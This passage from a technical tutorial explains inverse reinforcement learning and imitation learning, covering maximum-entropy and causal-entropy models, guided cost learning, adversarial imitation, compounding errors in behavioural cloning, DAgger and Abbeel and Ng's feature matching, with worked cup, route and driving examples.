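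In the cup example, suppose the margin is 1 for every route other than the one the person took. A carry by the wide route needs a slack of 1 − w if w is below 1, and none otherwise. A carry by the middle route needs 1 + w, because the wide route has the lower cost for any positive w. With eight wide carries and two middle ones, the total slack is 10 − 6w up to w = 1 and 2 + 2w beyond it, so the best weight is 1 if the penalty on slack is heavy enough. With six wide carries and four middle ones, the best weight is still 1. The designer's choice of margin determined the weight in both cases, and the change in how often the person lapsed did not affect it. Ziebart and colleagues object that the method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The method also can't assign a probability to a route.

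Bayesian methods multiply the prior probability of each candidate cost by the probability of the recorded behaviour under that cost. This requires a rule for how often a demonstrator makes a higher-cost choice. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir made the probability of an action proportional to exp(−Q), where Q is the cost of taking the action and then continuing optimally. Under this rule, the three routes have probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 if w = 1, and one third each if w = 0. The ten carries are about 244 times as probable under w = 1 as under w = 0, so someone who initially thought the two values equally likely would become almost certain that the person cares about the laptop.

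Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every cost rather than picking a single best guess, which suits a problem with an ambiguous answer. It is hard to compute because every candidate cost requires solving a forward problem. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that researchers had so far demonstrated Bayesian inference of rewards only in relatively simple settings, such as those with a small number of discrete states.

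### Deriving the maximum-entropy model

Ramachandran and Amir assumed the exponential, whereas Ziebart and colleagues derived one from a weaker assumption, Abbeel and Ng's condition that the model's average features should equal the demonstrator's. The person's average time near the laptop is (8 × 1 + 2 × 2)/10 = 1.2 seconds. Many sets of route probabilities give this average. If the direct route has probability t, the wide route must have probability 0.8 + 2t and the middle route 0.2 − 3t, where t can be any value from 0 to 1/15.

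Ziebart and colleagues chose among them using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the highest entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ p log p, is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Maximising it avoids adding preferences that the feature averages don't imply. Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification from game theory. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy choice minimises the expected logarithmic loss.

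The rest is a constrained maximisation. Let τ stand for a trajectory, f(τ) for its feature total and f̄ for the demonstrator's average. With a multiplier w for the feature condition and a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, the function to maximise is

−Σ p(τ) log p(τ) − w(Σ p(τ)f(τ) − f̄) − λ(Σ p(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives −log p(τ) − 1 − wf(τ) − λ = 0, and therefore

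p(τ) = exp(−wf(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−wf(τ)).

With several features, each has its own multiplier, and the exponent is minus the sum of the features weighted by their multipliers. That weighted sum is the cost c(τ), so the multipliers that enforce the feature averages are the weights of the cost, and a trajectory's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises. The *partition function* Z is the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

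To find w, one maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, L(w) = −wf̄ − log Z. Its derivative is

dL/dw = Σ p(τ)f(τ) − f̄,

the average feature the model predicts minus the average in the demonstrations. If the model predicts more time near the laptop than the person spent there, w is too low. At w = 1 the prediction is 1.36 seconds against the observed 1.2, so w should rise. The two agree at w ≈ 1.54, where the routes have probabilities of about 0.82, 0.18 and 0.01. The second derivative of L is minus the variance of the feature, which is never positive, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a false peak.

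A weight of zero no longer explains any behavior equally well, because it predicts that the person uses all three routes equally often, and ten carries are enough to make that implausible. The scale of the weights now matters too, because doubling w predicts more consistent choices from the same preferences. The scale therefore combines how much the person cares with how reliably they act on it, which one might want to separate. A person who never lapsed would have an average of exactly 1, which no finite weight can match, so the fit would increase w without limit unless a penalty stopped it.

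The fit uses only the average of the demonstrations, so fourteen wide carries and one direct carry, which also average 1.2 seconds, give the same w ≈ 1.54. But the fitted model gives the direct route a probability below 1 in 100, and this person took it once in fifteen carries. The model also assumes that departures from the best route are random, so it infers the wrong cost for a person who errs consistently in one direction.

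Economists derived the same choice probabilities by assuming that a person always picks the best option, but that the value of each option includes a random shock the observer can't see. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the two theories predict the same behaviour from the same reward. Records of states and actions therefore can't show whether a person was choosing at random or responding to something unrecorded.

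### When the outcome is partly chance

So far, the demonstrator alone has determined the trajectory. If chance also plays a part, one approximation is to multiply exp(−c(τ)) by the probability that the dynamics allow the trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues did this in 2008 for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The approximation can fail badly. Suppose a shortcut costs 1 if all goes well, but half the time the cup tips over onto the laptop, at a cost of 100. A detour always costs 2. The shortcut without a spill gets a weight of 0.5 × exp(−1) ≈ 0.18, the shortcut with a spill gets practically zero, and the detour gets exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator will take the shortcut 58 per cent of the time and almost never spill anything, as if the demonstrator could choose to be lucky for a small extra cost. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example,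 simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, and describe the implied behaviour as risk-seeking.

The solution is to count only the randomness in the choices. The entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the dynamics, which, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, acts as a bonus for heading into unpredictable states. *Causal entropy* leaves that part out. It adds up the entropy of each action given only what the demonstrator could know at that moment. Maximising it subject to the same feature averages gives

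Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

V(s) = −log Σₐ exp(−Q(s, a)),

π(a|s) = exp(V(s) − Q(s, a)),

where s′ is the next state. These are Bellman's equations with a *soft minimum* in place of the ordinary one. The expectation over the next state now sits inside Q, so the shortcut's cost is its average, 50.5, and the model expects the demonstrator to take it about once in 10²¹ carries.

The gradient is still the predicted features minus the demonstrated ones. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal model and the trajectory model are identical if the dynamics are deterministic. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to behaviour that continues indefinitely, replacing the total entropy with the average entropy per step.

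### Computing the partition function

With three routes, Z is a sum of three terms. A task of 100 steps with four actions at each step has about 10⁶⁰ trajectories, each of which adds a term to Z, and every change in the weights changes every term.

If the states are few enough to list, dynamic programming avoids enumerating the paths. Consider a driver with three routes to a destination, each with a total cost of 2. One route runs there directly. The other two share a street to a junction, which costs 1, and then split. We compute Z backwards from the destination, where it is 1. At the junction it is 2 × exp(−1) ≈ 0.74, and at the start it is exp(−1) × 0.74 + exp(−2) ≈ 0.27 + 0.14. The street to the junction accounts for two thirds of the total at the start, so the driver takes it with probability 2/3, and each of the three routes has probability 1/3. A second pass, forwards from the start,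 gives the expected number of visits to each state and hence the predicted features.

Ziebart and colleagues used three such routes to criticise the Bayesian action model. That model compares only the best continuation of each action, so it gives the two streets at the start equal probability. The direct route then has a probability of 50 per cent and the other two, which share the other street, have 25 per cent each, although all three routes are equally good. On the return trip, where the three routes split immediately, the model would give each a probability of one third.

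Ziebart and colleagues tested the difference on taxi routes in Pittsburgh. GPS receivers recorded 25 drivers for 12 weeks as they drove more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The cost had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After fitting the models to a fifth of the usable trips, the researchers predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The maximum-entropy prediction matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's route, by distance, on 53 per cent of trips. The best version of the action model did so on 51 per cent, maximum margin planning on 47 per cent, and choosing the fastest route on 43 per cent. The advantage over the action model is statistically significant but small.

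These scores measure how well the models predict routes. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) recommend judging a learned reward by how much value its policy loses under the true reward. That isn't possible here because nobody knows what the taxi drivers were optimising.

Dynamic programming needs a value for every state, and a robot arm has far too many states to list. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid the sum by looking only at the neighbourhood of the recorded trajectory. They replace the total cost there with a quadratic function of the controls, for which the integral that defines Z has an exact formula. Let g be the slope of the total cost with respect to the controls, H its matrix of second derivatives, and d the number of controls. The probability of the recorded controls is then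 approximately

exp(−½ gᵀH⁻¹g) × |H|^½ × (2π)^(−d/2).

The first factor is largest when the slope is zero, which is the stationarity condition. The determinant |H| is larger when the cost rises steeply in every direction away from the demonstration, so the fit favours cost functions with this property. This excludes the zero cost, which satisfies stationarity but has no curvature.

For the noisy two-step recording with controls of −5.5 and −2.2, the cost is quadratic, so the formula is exact. The most likely ratio v/w is about 1.23, between the residual method's 1.21 and the bilevel fit's 1.26. The fit also determines the scale of the weights, with w ≈ 11. A recording further from optimal would have produced smaller weights.

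Levine and Koltun's method assumes only that small changes can't improve the demonstration. They describe a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on an unnecessarily long route. A method that assumes global optimality would produce a cost that favors long routes, whereas theirs fits the cost to the turns and ignores the choice of route. This is a drawback in the cup example, because the main evidence about the laptop is that the person avoids the direct route. The method also requires known dynamics. The formula fails if the recorded trajectory lies on a ridge of the cost, where H has the wrong sign, so Levine and Koltun start the fit with an artificial feature that adds curvature and gradually remove it.

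Sampling can include alternatives further away. If a sampler produces trajectories with known probabilities q(τ), averaging exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) over the samples gives an estimate of Z. These ratios are *importance weights*, which correct for how often the sampler produces each trajectory. Suppose a sampler produces the wide route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, and four samples match those proportions. Their unweighted average time near the laptop is 2 seconds. With importance weights for w = 1, the average is 1.36 seconds, which is the correct prediction.

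The correction is reliable only if the sampler often produces low-cost trajectories. A robot arm moving at random will almost never put a plate in a rack, so nearly all of its samples have negligible weight and the estimate depends on the remaining few. The best sampler would produce trajectories in proportion to exp(−c(τ)), but that requires knowing the cost being learned. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) approximates this sampler for driving with Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves a trajectory's controls towards lower cost and adds random noise. Computing the direction of lower cost requires a known model of the dynamics.

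### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improved the sampler and the cost together, on a robot whose dynamics they did not know. Their cost is a neural network applied to the robot's state, plus a fixed penalty on motor torque. Someone first supplies demonstrations and an initial controller, which can be random or can roughly follow the average demonstration. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

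1. Run the controller on the robot several times and record the trajectories.
2. Add these to all the samples from earlier rounds.
3. Adjust the network to lower the cost of the demonstrations and raise the cost of the samples, each in proportion to its importance weight.
4. Improve the controller under the new cost, and return to step 1.

With N demonstrations τᵢ and M samples τⱼ, step 3 reduces the quantity

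(1/N) Σ c(τᵢ) + log[(1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ)],

which is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations with the sampled estimate in place of Z. Between updates of the cost the controller takes only one step of improvement, so there is no full forward problem to solve. As the controller improves, it samples more of the trajectories that the current cost rates as good, and these are the ones that matter most for Z. If they don't resemble the demonstrations, the next update makes them more expensive.

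For step 4, Finn and colleagues use the latest samples to fit a separate linear model of the dynamics for each moment of the movement. They then compute a better controller for those models, limiting how far it can depart from the previous one so that the models stay roughly valid. An entropy term keeps some variety in the controller's movements, because identical samples would be useless for estimating Z.

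The samples come from many successive controllers, so the importance weights use the average of all those controllers' probabilities as q. Finn and colleagues also had to add demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise, the network can lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit while the estimate of Z stays the same, and they report that this happened frequently. The probability that a person produces a given demonstration is unknown, so they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the demonstrations and used its probabilities instead.

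Other researchers had suggested dropping the importance weights. Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass, with 40 demonstrations from known distributions. Without the weights, the method recovered about the right average movement but greatly overestimated its variation. Without the entropy term, the variation shrank to zero. With both, the method came close to the true average and variation.

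A network with thousands of parameters can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many useless ways, for example by giving a low cost to exactly the states in the recordings. Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. The other, for tasks that consist of reaching a goal, penalises marked rises in cost during a demonstration, so that the cost tends to fall as the task progresses. Without the first penalty, a simulated robot arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. The second improved performance in three of four settings. The designers no longer had to choose features, but they still had to supply some knowledge of what a sensible cost looks like.

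Finn and colleagues then tried two tasks on a PR2, a research robot with human-sized arms. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations by moving the robot's arm by hand, though an appendix counts 20 for one of the tasks, which was to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. For that task, the researchers first wrote a cost themselves. With that cost, the robot moved quickly but too aggressively, and it cracked one of the plates while learning.

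In the other task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another, which it could locate only through a camera. The score was the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup. Finn and colleagues compared their method with relative entropy IRL, an earlier method with a fixed sampler. They adapted the earlier method to use the same kind of network as their own.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own controller | Guided cost learning, learned cost reoptimised |
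|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the raw state | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The robot needed 90 runs to learn the dish task, and 75 and 130 runs for two positions of the target cup, fewer than the earlier method used. The tests covered few positions, but the differences are too large to be a scoring artifact. The quadratic cost's failure also suggests that pouring required the network, at least without hand-made features.

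The last column helps show whether the method learned the goal. To score the method's own controller, Finn and colleagues ran the whole procedure, including the adjustments to the cost, at a new position of the plate or cup. When they instead kept the learned cost fixed and trained a new controller on it from scratch, the dish task still succeeded every time, but the success rate for pouring fell to 34 per cent. They concluded that for complex movements the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and pointed out that one can keep the controller and discard the cost. That is reasonable if the robot only has to perform the demonstrated task, but it leaves the robot with no goal to plan for in a new situation.

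### Returning a policy instead of a cost

If the cost is going to be discarded, there may be no need to learn it. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the discounted number of times it visits each state-action pair. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that if one infers an unrestricted cost by maximum causal entropy and then optimises a policy for it with the same entropy bonus, that policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The costs act as the multipliers that enforce this match, as the weight w did for the average feature. One can therefore try to match the occupancies directly, without learning a cost.

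With limited data, an exact match would be a mistake because the learner would have to avoid every state that doesn't appear in the recordings. Ho and Ermon relax the condition with an idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another is trained to distinguish them from real examples. Here the second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. The learner uses log D as its cost and changes its policy slightly to reduce it. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, much as in guided cost learning.

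Suppose a learner takes the wide route in 71 per cent of carries and the middle route in 26 per cent, while the person takes them in 80 and 20 per cent. The best possible discriminator gives D = 0.71/(0.71 + 0.80) ≈ 0.47 for the wide route and 0.26/(0.26 + 0.20) ≈ 0.57 for the middle one. The wide route has the lower cost, so the learner shifts towards it. Once the frequencies agree, D is 1/2 everywhere and all routes have the same cost, so a successful run produces a good policy but a cost that contains no information. Kang stresses that the discriminator measures only the ratio between two sets of frequencies, and that one cannot extract the demonstrator's reward from it without further assumptions.

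Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, using programs trained on the true cost as demonstrators. It nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest task, a simulated walking humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task. The method needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as the demonstrator needed to learn the task from the true cost. That much practice is far easier to get in a simulator than on a robot.

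Good scores on such tasks can also come from the rules of the simulation. Gleave and Toyer cite Kostrikov and colleagues, who found this in Hopper, the one of Ho and Ermon's nine tasks that uses a one-legged robot. An attempt ends when the robot falls, so a constant reward for every moment before then produces seemingly competent behaviour without any demonstrations.

### Later methods

No single method has replaced guided cost learning and adversarial imitation. Later work has mostly tried to avoid practice runs, unstable training between two competing networks, or having to solve the forward problem repeatedly. According to Kang, adversarial IRL, which tries to recover a reusable reward from the discriminator, is among the methods that still need fresh samples from the learner and can fail to converge.

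IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, learns the function Q in the soft Bellman equations and calculates the cost from it afterwards:

c(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

Any Q the program finds is then the correct one for the resulting cost, so the method doesn't need to solve a forward problem or train against a second network. Kang shows that the data-fitting part of the objective is the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, as in behavioural cloning. Many costs fit the data equally well, and the method uses a penalty on large rewards to choose among them.

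Other methods learn only from a fixed set of recordings. A 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues estimates the dynamics from the recordings, solves the forward problem under the current reward, adjusts the reward and repeats. It also penalises optimistic estimates about states outside the data. Kang considers this penalty useful, but says the method otherwise has the same weaknesses as older econometric estimators, including errors in the estimated dynamics and the heavy computation needed to run one optimisation inside another.

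A 2025 method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues avoids both the nested optimisation and the model of the dynamics. It fits Q to the demonstrator's choices while requiring the Bellman equation to hold for one *anchor* action in each state. The user must know the reward for that action in advance. Economists can often use an action such as not buying anything and set its reward to zero. It's less clear what the anchor would be for a robot arm. The method's guarantees also depend on technical conditions on the networks and the data.

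Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two parts of the problem completely. They first estimate the demonstrator's policy π and then reconstruct a reward from it. In terms of costs, they prove that those compatible with π are exactly

c(s, a) = g(s) − λ log π(a|s) − γE[g(s′)],

where λ is the weight on entropy and g is essentially any function of the state. The middle term makes rarely chosen actions expensive, and the demonstrations determine it. They do not determine g, so Belomestny and colleagues choose it by least squares, and they present the result as a standard representative of the compatible rewards rather than as the demonstrator's own.

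## Why a few demonstrations can be enough

Demonstrations take people's time, so a method that needs only a few has a practical advantage. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng argued that inferring a cost takes far fewer demonstrations than copying the demonstrator. Researchers have since found that copying can need less data than expected, and have identified more precisely when inferring a cost helps.

In 1997 Atkeson and Schaal had a robot arm follow a demonstrated trajectory by penalising the squared distance from it. This kind of copying needs only one recording, but the arm's only goal is to repeat that recording. Behavioural cloning avoids this limitation if the policy responds correctly in the states it reaches.

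### How small errors add up

Supervised learning normally assumes that a program will meet the same kinds of cases in use as in training. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its own actions affect which states come next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors can therefore compound, adding a cost that grows with the square of the task's length.

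Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the demonstrator visits. The chance that it makes at least one mistake is at most Tε. After its first mistake, it may be in a state unlike any in the recordings, and in the worst case it incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

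For example, if ε is 0.001 and the policy never recovers from a mistake, the expected extra cost is about 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a program learned to steer around a track floating in space by imitating a person. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the person's laps were much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where it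 had no example to follow, and got stuck.

### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues' remedy was to collect demonstrations in the states where the learner needs them. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each state it reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the data and trains again. After several rounds, the data include the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

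The new bound depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator starts with control of the whole task and the steps are handed over to the learner one at a time, each handover adds at most u when the two disagree at that step, and nothing when they agree. The total added cost is therefore at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the learner adds at most 1 to the cost of a 200-step task. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

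In the kart game, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, with about one lap of data in each. With an earlier interactive method, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The drawback is that someone must keep supplying the correct action while the learner is in control. A planning program can do this indefinitely, but a person has to judge the right steering angle for a kart that the learner is driving.

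### When cloning avoids the penalty

In the T² argument, a longer task increases both the chance of a mistake and the loss that can follow it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the chance of a mistake need not grow with the length of the task.

The reason is easiest to see if the learner has a finite list of N deterministic policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. Take a wrong policy that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction ρ of all trajectories. Each recording exposes it with probability ρ, so it agrees with all n recordings with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−ρn). With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that agrees with all the recordings therefore has

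ρ ≤ log(N/δ)/n.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. With 1,000 candidate policies, 100 recordings and δ = 0.05, ρ is at most about 0.1. The learner will then follow the demonstrator throughout at least 90 per cent of new trajectories, whether they last 100 steps or 10,000. A longer trajectory gives a wrong policy more opportunities to fail, but it also makes each recording more likely to rule that policy out.

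Foster and colleagues prove a more general version for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which adds up −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated actions. Language models are trained to predict text with the same loss. If R is the largest possible total cost, the learner's expected extra cost is at most 8R log(2N/δ)/n. When every step can cost up to 1, R equals T, so this bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

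This result holds only if the list includes the demonstrator's policy and the demonstrator is deterministic. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the error may fall only as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². The policy should also use the same parameters at every step, because otherwise log N grows with T and the quadratic penalty returns.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural networks trained to control a simulated walking figure and to play an Atari game. The loss in performance, relative to the demonstrator's total reward, did not grow with the length of these tasks, but it did in a task of closing a series of brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy.

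The kart and Mario experiments probably didn't meet these conditions. The kart's controller computed its steering as a weighted sum of pixel values, which is unlikely to reproduce a person's driving exactly. The Mario planner had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future, while the learner had only image features and a short history. More data can't make a learner with such limits match its expert, but DAgger can still teach it to recover from its mistakes.

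Robots pose a further problem because their actions are continuous. The argument above counts exact agreement, and a learned motor command will almost never exactly equal the demonstrator's. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks in which small errors can grow by 5 per cent per step, up to a ceiling. At that rate, an error grows by a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200. Errors can grow this way even though the system is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control.

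The construction uses two possible systems, each with a demonstrator that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The recordings contain too little information to tell which system the learner faces. The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings, including cost inference, if the learned policy is smooth, has no memory, and any randomness in it doesn't depend on the state. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by rejecting every destabilising policy. These are worst cases. The walking figure also has continuous actions but showed no such growth.

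One way robot engineers have improved cloning is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a series of actions and carries out several before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. For other systems, they add random noise to the demonstrator's actions while recording, so that the data include the demonstrator's corrections of small deviations. This serves much the same purpose as DAgger, but without repeatedly asking the demonstrator what to do.

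Nearly every large robot policy now uses action chunking, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). They found that on Libero, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did at least as well as a chunked policy. People's actions were easiest to predict from the camera image from ten steps earlier, which suggests that human demonstrators don't simply react to the present state. Lazzati and colleagues also found that using older observations reduces compounding errors, and that a chunked policy gains some of the robustness of an average over several policies. Methods that infer a cost therefore have to compete with copying that works much better than it did in the kart game.

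### Matching the demonstrator's features

The argument that a cost needs fewer demonstrations has three premises:

1. The demonstrator's cost has only a few unknown weights.
2. The machine knows the dynamics, or can learn them by practising in a simulator or on the real system.
3. Planning with the inferred cost gives good actions even in states that no demonstration reached.

If these hold, the demonstrations only need to provide information about the weights, and the planner can compute the rest. Abbeel and Ng used this idea to build an algorithm with a guarantee. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. The demonstrator's feature expectations, written μ_E, are estimated from the recordings. Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories, this one keeps a list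 of policies. In each round, it finds the weights that most favour the demonstrator over the listed policies, then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. Abbeel and Ng limit the weight vector to length at most 1, and they stop when the demonstrator's margin over the best listed policy is at most ε.

At the end, the designer can inspect the policies and choose one. Or the machine can pick one at random before each trajectory, with probabilities that bring its average features as close as possible to μ_E.

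In the earlier cup example, the straight route takes 10 steps, 3 of them above the laptop, so its feature totals are (10, 3). The detour's are (14, 0). Suppose a person takes the detour three times out of four, for an average of (13, 0.75). If the algorithm starts with the straight route, subtracting that route's totals from the person's average gives (3, −2.25). With these numbers as reward weights (their overall scale makes no difference), the straight route scores 23.25 and the detour 42, so the algorithm adds the detour to its list. Taking the detour with probability 3/4 and the straight route otherwise then matches the person's average exactly.

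The weights that led to this match are absurd, because they reward the robot for every extra step. The resulting policy still performs exactly as well as the person under any weights on these two features, including the true ones. But if a third route of 20 steps opened up, a planner using these weights would choose it.

### Why the number of states doesn't matter

The proof of the guarantee has three parts. The first is the earlier point that a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of μ_E also performs within ε of the demonstrator, because the weights have length at most 1.

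The algorithm must also finish. Let μ̄ be the point closest to μ_E that a mixture of the policies found so far can reach, and use μ_E − μ̄ as the next weights. The best policy for these weights scores at least as well as the demonstrator, so its feature expectations lie at least as far in that direction as μ_E. Mixing in some of this policy therefore moves μ̄ closer to μ_E. Abbeel and Ng show that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time until it falls below ε, and that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

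k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

Finally, the recordings must give a good enough estimate of μ_E. Each of its k components is an average over trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of a sample can stray from the true average, gives the number of trajectories that is sufficient for the learner to come within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ:

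m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula because the recordings are only used to estimate k averages. But the number of trajectories it gives is still large. With 10 features, δ = 0.05 and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, which allows a loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, it gives about 12,000. Halving the permitted loss quadruples the number.

Abbeel and Ng used far fewer trajectories in practice. Their first test used a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square regions. A few randomly chosen regions carried rewards, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of sending the agent in a random direction. The features recorded which region the agent was in. For this task, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories at the same accuracy, but the algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance with a few. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng told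 it which regions had rewards.

The copying methods in this test needed many more demonstrations or never performed as well. One repeated the demonstrator's action in demonstrated states and moved at random elsewhere, so it needed demonstrations covering a large part of the grid. Two others used a single rule for each region and were too crude to match the demonstrator. These were weak baselines because none could generalise the way a neural network does. The test was also designed to satisfy the premises, since the true reward was a weighted sum of the given features and the planner had the exact dynamics.

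The second test was a simulated highway on which the learner's car drove faster than all the others. It could steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Abbeel and Ng used 15 features to describe the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, which gave a single trajectory of 1,200 samples per style.

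| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Reward weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Stay in the right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
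| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The algorithm learned to hit cars as readily as to avoid them, because it was designed only to match the demonstrator. Two of the driving styles spent the same share of time in collision, but their learned weights differ. Demonstrations from the driver who came back onto the road to hit cars produced a clear reward for collisions. For the driver who ignored other cars, the collision weight was almost zero and the weight on the middle lane was 0.81. Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make sense, although their theory guarantees nothing about them.

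One demonstration was enough here partly because the formula gives a worst-case estimate. It counts a trajectory as one observation and allows each feature total to vary as widely as possible, whereas two minutes of highway driving include many encounters with other cars. The test was also less demanding than the guarantee. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score the result against, and they chose the final policies by inspection. The match was sometimes loose. The driver who hit as many cars as possible spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the learner spent only 32 per cent there.

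Learning the dynamics takes data too. Guided cost learning needed few demonstrations but many practice runs on the robot. Knowing the dynamics also doesn't always reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, even one that knows the dynamics, has an expected loss of at least order T/n.

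The premise about planning is the weakest, because the guarantee covers only average performance from the usual starting states under the same dynamics. In states the demonstrator avoided, a planner could still choose badly, as it could with the weights that rewarded extra steps.

### Where the saving comes from

Abbeel and Ng's bound on the error falls as 1/√n for n demonstrations, and later theory for cost inference long had the same slow rate. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improves the rate to 1/n for the maximum-causal-entropy model with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. This rate applies to the squared error in the weights and to the mismatch between learner and demonstrator, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of a demonstrated trajectory's probability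 under the demonstrator's policy to its probability under the learner's.

If the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator fits the model, the expected mismatch with d weights and n demonstrations approaches d/(2n) as n grows. For the cup, which has a single weight, that is about 0.05 after ten carries and 0.005 after a hundred. Ten weights would require ten times as many carries for the same mismatch. The error in the weights themselves shrinks more slowly, because only its square falls as 1/n. In the earlier example with three routes, if the true weight is 1, the typical error is roughly 0.5 after ten carries and 0.15 after a hundred.

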